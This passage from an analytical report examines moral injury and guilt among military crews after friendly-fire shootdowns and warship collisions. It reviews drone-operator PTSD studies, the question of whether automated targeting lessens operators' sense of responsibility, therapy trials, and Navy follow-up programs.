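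A sailor who operated one of the ship's missile launchers said he had wondered at first whether they had made a mistake, but that the captain's assurance had settled his doubts. He said the welcome had "eased a lot of the guilt we might have had" and that he felt none. The navigator said some of the crew had been depressed until letters of support arrived. A chaplain who had spent about a week aboard said he had not seen "a single depressed sailor".

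This is weak evidence about lasting harm. The men were talking to reporters at an event the Navy had organised, and moral injury may take years to show. Part of their comfort also came from blaming Iran and from being told they had made the right decision, although the Navy's own inquiry had found serious errors on the ship.

Captain Jim Wang, the AWACS officer tried over the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, said his crew went silent when they heard what the F-15s had hit, and then everybody kept saying that it could not have happened. In the Los Angeles Times' *Officer Charged in Friendly-Fire Deaths Seeks Exoneration* (1994), he said there were things he could have done "had I had the right information". The remark combines some self-reproach with a complaint about what others had failed to tell him.

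After his acquittal, Wang said, "I've still been dirtied" (Ruane, 1995, *Officer Cleared In 'Friendly-Fire' Shootdown*). He had consistently called himself a scapegoat, and he planned to keep pressing for a congressional hearing. Before the trial, the mother of one dead crewman told the Los Angeles Times that she felt sorry that Wang alone faced charges, but "it's better to still have your life".

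Lieutenant Sarah Coppock, who was in charge of the Fitzgerald's bridge, told her court-martial that she thought every day about what she "could have done differently", according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald Officer of the Deck Pleads Guilty* (2018). Remorse can help a defendant at sentencing, but that doesn't mean hers was insincere.

The fullest record concerns the ship's captain, Bryce Benson. The collision trapped him in his wrecked cabin and injured his brain, so the danger alone could explain much of his PTSD. But ProPublica reported that in 2019 his therapist wrote to the admiral deciding on his retirement that the Navy's continued pursuit of him had worsened his symptoms and "stymied his progress". Benson described trying to keep his guilt separate from his sense of who he was.

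Discipline may also have delayed his treatment. Doctors had recommended specialist care in the United States, but a Navy lawyer told him that he could not leave Japan until any appeal against his punishment was over. He immediately gave up his right to appeal, and reached the hospital nearly nine weeks after the doctors' recommendation. The Navy said that the disciplinary process had not affected his move. This is only one case, and a therapist's letter supporting her patient is not neutral, but it is unusually direct evidence that the way an institution assigns blame can add to the harm done by the accident.

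Alfredo Sanchez, the McCain's captain, declined to comment to ProPublica. Most of the testimony from his ship comes from survivors and rescuers, whom nobody had blamed. ProPublica's *Warship Accidents Left Sailors Traumatized. The Navy Struggled to Treat Them* reports that one medic who had treated burns and handled human remains waited a year for a PTSD diagnosis. Blame still spread to sailors who had done nothing wrong. Former Fitzgerald officers said that new shipmates mocked the ship's sailors with the line "Don't let the Fitzgerald sailor drive!"

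No member of the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado seems to have spoken publicly about how the shootdown affected them. They waited almost 14 months for a public finding in their favour, until American Forces Press Service reported Central Command's conclusion in May 2004.

### Measurements from drone crews and veterans

The nearest measurements come from drone crews, who also kill from a console. In *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, Chappelle, Goodman, Reardon and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 operators anonymously with a standard PTSD checklist. They found that 4.3 per cent had symptoms matching the diagnosis, compared with 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment and less than 1 per cent in drone operators' medical records. The gap between the survey and the records suggests that many operators with symptoms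 never see a doctor about them.

*Mental health diagnoses and counseling among pilots of remotely piloted aircraft* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. After adjusting for differences such as age and past deployments, it found no significant difference in mental health problems. Medical records probably miss many cases in both groups, so this result is weaker evidence than the large sample suggests.

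The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* is more pessimistic. It reports levels of PTSD among drone operators similar to, and sometimes higher than, those of certain combat troops, and describes significant moral injury from remote killing and civilian deaths. It cites a study by Nelson and colleagues in which 8.2 per cent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. That is nearly twice the Air Force figure but below the range for returning troops that Chappelle and colleagues used. The three studies differ in service, method and period, so they do not establish which group suffers more.

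PTSD rates also miss much of what moral injury is meant to describe. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a survey of Swedish military veterans, 504 respondents (26 per cent) reported a morally challenging situation on deployment. Several described feeling powerless, for instance when commanders forbade them to rescue people under attack. Only eight of the 504 scored above the threshold for moral injury.

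*Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder* pooled studies from several occupations and found much higher figures for exposure to morally troubling events. Across occupations, people reported betrayal by others more often than their own transgressions.

| Group | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force drone operators (Chappelle and colleagues) | PTSD symptoms, anonymous survey | 4.3% |
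| US Army drone operators (Nelson and colleagues) | New PTSD within 24 months | 8.2% |
| Swedish veterans who reported a morally challenging event | Moral injury score above a threshold | 1.6% |
| Armed forces, pooled studies | Exposure to a potentially morally injurious event | 59% |
| Several occupations, pooled studies | Exposure to betrayal | 46% |
| Several occupations, pooled studies | Exposure to one's own transgressions | 31% |
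| Health workers, pooled studies | Clinically relevant signs of moral injury | 45% |

The range from 1.6 to 45 per cent reflects differences in questionnaires and thresholds as well as in the people studied. In the pooled studies, the rate of post-traumatic embitterment disorder, a proposed diagnosis for people left bitter by an injustice, fell from 37 per cent at the lowest threshold to 11 per cent at the highest. *Defining Moral Injury* notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition of moral injury, and *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* notes that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals includes it.

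None of these figures comes from air defence crews who had shot down the wrong aircraft. Such people are few, and armed forces often withhold their names, so they would be difficult to study. Drone crews are an imperfect substitute because they may watch a target for hours and see the bodies afterwards, and they usually hit what they meant to hit. A Patriot crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft sees a symbol and learns later that it killed people on its own side.

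### Does automation lighten the burden?

Some evidence suggests that automation makes a lethal error less troubling for the operator. In the drone simulation described earlier, people whom the software left with a single option felt less responsible for a crash. Litz and colleagues cite a study of Vietnam veterans by Fontana and colleagues, in which active roles in killing were more strongly related to PTSD and suicide than passive ones. If software finds, labels and proposes the target, the operator's role becomes more passive, so the same mistake might trouble them less.

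Fontana and colleagues counted failing to prevent a killing as an active role. A human on the loop, whose job is to stop wrong engagements, fails to prevent a killing if a lethal one goes ahead. Under that classification, automation may change the operator's role from killing to failing to prevent a killing, but the role would still be active.

Testimony from a friendly-fire death that involved no automation also suggests that people feel responsible for more than they caused. In 2004, one of the soldiers who shot at Corporal Patrick Tillman in Afghanistan fired after seeing his squad leader fire. Forensic experts later concluded that this soldier's bullets probably did not kill Tillman, but he said in NPR's *Soldier Speaks Decade After Pat Tillman's Friendly Fire Death* that this changed nothing. He had relied on someone else's identification of the target, much as an operator relies on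 a label. His response resembles what Williams called agent-regret.

Neither side has strong evidence. The simulation measured feelings minutes after an imaginary crash in which nobody died, and the soldier is one person who chose to speak. None of this work compares operators of manual and automated weapons who made similar mistakes.

Automation may also change the kind of injury more than its severity. *Exploring the association between moral injury and posttraumatic stress symptoms* describes a later distinction by Litz and colleagues between shame, which typically follows one's own acts, and lost trust, which follows the acts of others. A crew that learns its software had a known fault may feel less ashamed and more betrayed. Researchers could test this with existing questionnaires, which score the two kinds of event separately.

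### Treatment

Litz and colleagues proposed a treatment in eight steps. The therapist builds a relationship with the patient, explains the approach, has the patient relive the event and examines what it has come to mean to them. The patient then holds an imagined conversation with a benevolent moral authority whose judgement they respect. The last three steps are making amends, reconnecting with other people and planning for the long term. The imagined conversation seems useful for operators who cannot expect forgiveness from the dead airmen's families or their own service.

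Trials since then are encouraging but limited. In *Adaptive disclosure, a combat-specific PTSD treatment*, Litz, Rusowicz-Orazem, Doros and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 122 Marines and sailors to either a treatment developed from this approach or an established PTSD therapy. The new treatment was no less effective, but this does not show that it was better for moral injury.

Norman, Capone, Panza and colleagues (2022), in *A clinical trial comparing trauma-informed guilt reduction therapy*, assigned 145 veterans with deployment-related guilt to either a brief therapy aimed at guilt or general supportive care. Guilt, PTSD symptoms and depression fell more in the guilt therapy group. Maguen, Burkman, Madden and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of killing in war*, tested a therapy for veterans who had killed and found that treated veterans improved more than those on a waiting list. That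 trial had only 33 participants, and because the comparison group was on a waiting list, the improvement may have come from regular attention from a therapist rather than the therapy's content.

These trials recruited combat veterans in general, so they are better evidence that guilt after war is treatable than of what works after a shootdown. The therapies address the patient's own feelings and beliefs, and cannot correct a misleading report or clear an operator's name.

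### What institutions can do

After the 2017 collisions, the Navy's Project ORION called or emailed each of the roughly 550 crew members at six months and again at a year, rather than waiting for them to ask for help. According to ProPublica, it reached about two thirds of them, and about 20 per cent of those it reached, or roughly 70 people, requested mental health care. Some of them might otherwise have gone without. However, the project had no comparison group, and some sailors waited weeks or months for an appointment.

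More than 100 of the McCain's sailors stayed with the ship during repairs, and sailors from the crew said that remaining together had helped. The Navy sent many of the Fitzgerald's sailors to other destroyers, where several got worse. The psychologist David Rudd, who specialises in military PTSD, said that a quick return to duty could make existing symptoms harder to treat. But the two crews had been through different accidents, so the contrast does not prove that separation made the Fitzgerald's sailors worse.

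A public finding that the system contributed to the error might ease an operator's guilt and repair some trust, but the evidence is anecdotal and mixed. Reassurance from their captain and the public seems to have helped some of the Vincennes crew. Wang's acquittal cleared him of the charge but, as he said, raised "even more questions about what could have gone wrong". In February 2019 a ProPublica investigation traced the Fitzgerald collision to failures by senior Navy leaders, but Benson still spoke of shame later that year. A news outlet's findings may mean less to an officer than an admission from the service that had accused him.

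The content of a finding probably matters too, since telling a crew that they made no mistake may comfort them only until they read the evidence. An account that separates their own errors from those that began with designers, trainers or commanders is harder to hear at first, but later disclosures are less likely to undermine it. Shay thinks betrayal is the more preventable kind of moral injury, because armed forces can choose and support better leaders. In air defence, preventing it would include warning crews about known faults before a shootdown.

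The Navy told ProPublica that it planned to make ORION permanent. If the Navy asked crews about guilt and trust at each contact, it could compare their answers before and after an inquiry published its findings. That would be better evidence than a few interviews, though it would not be a controlled trial.
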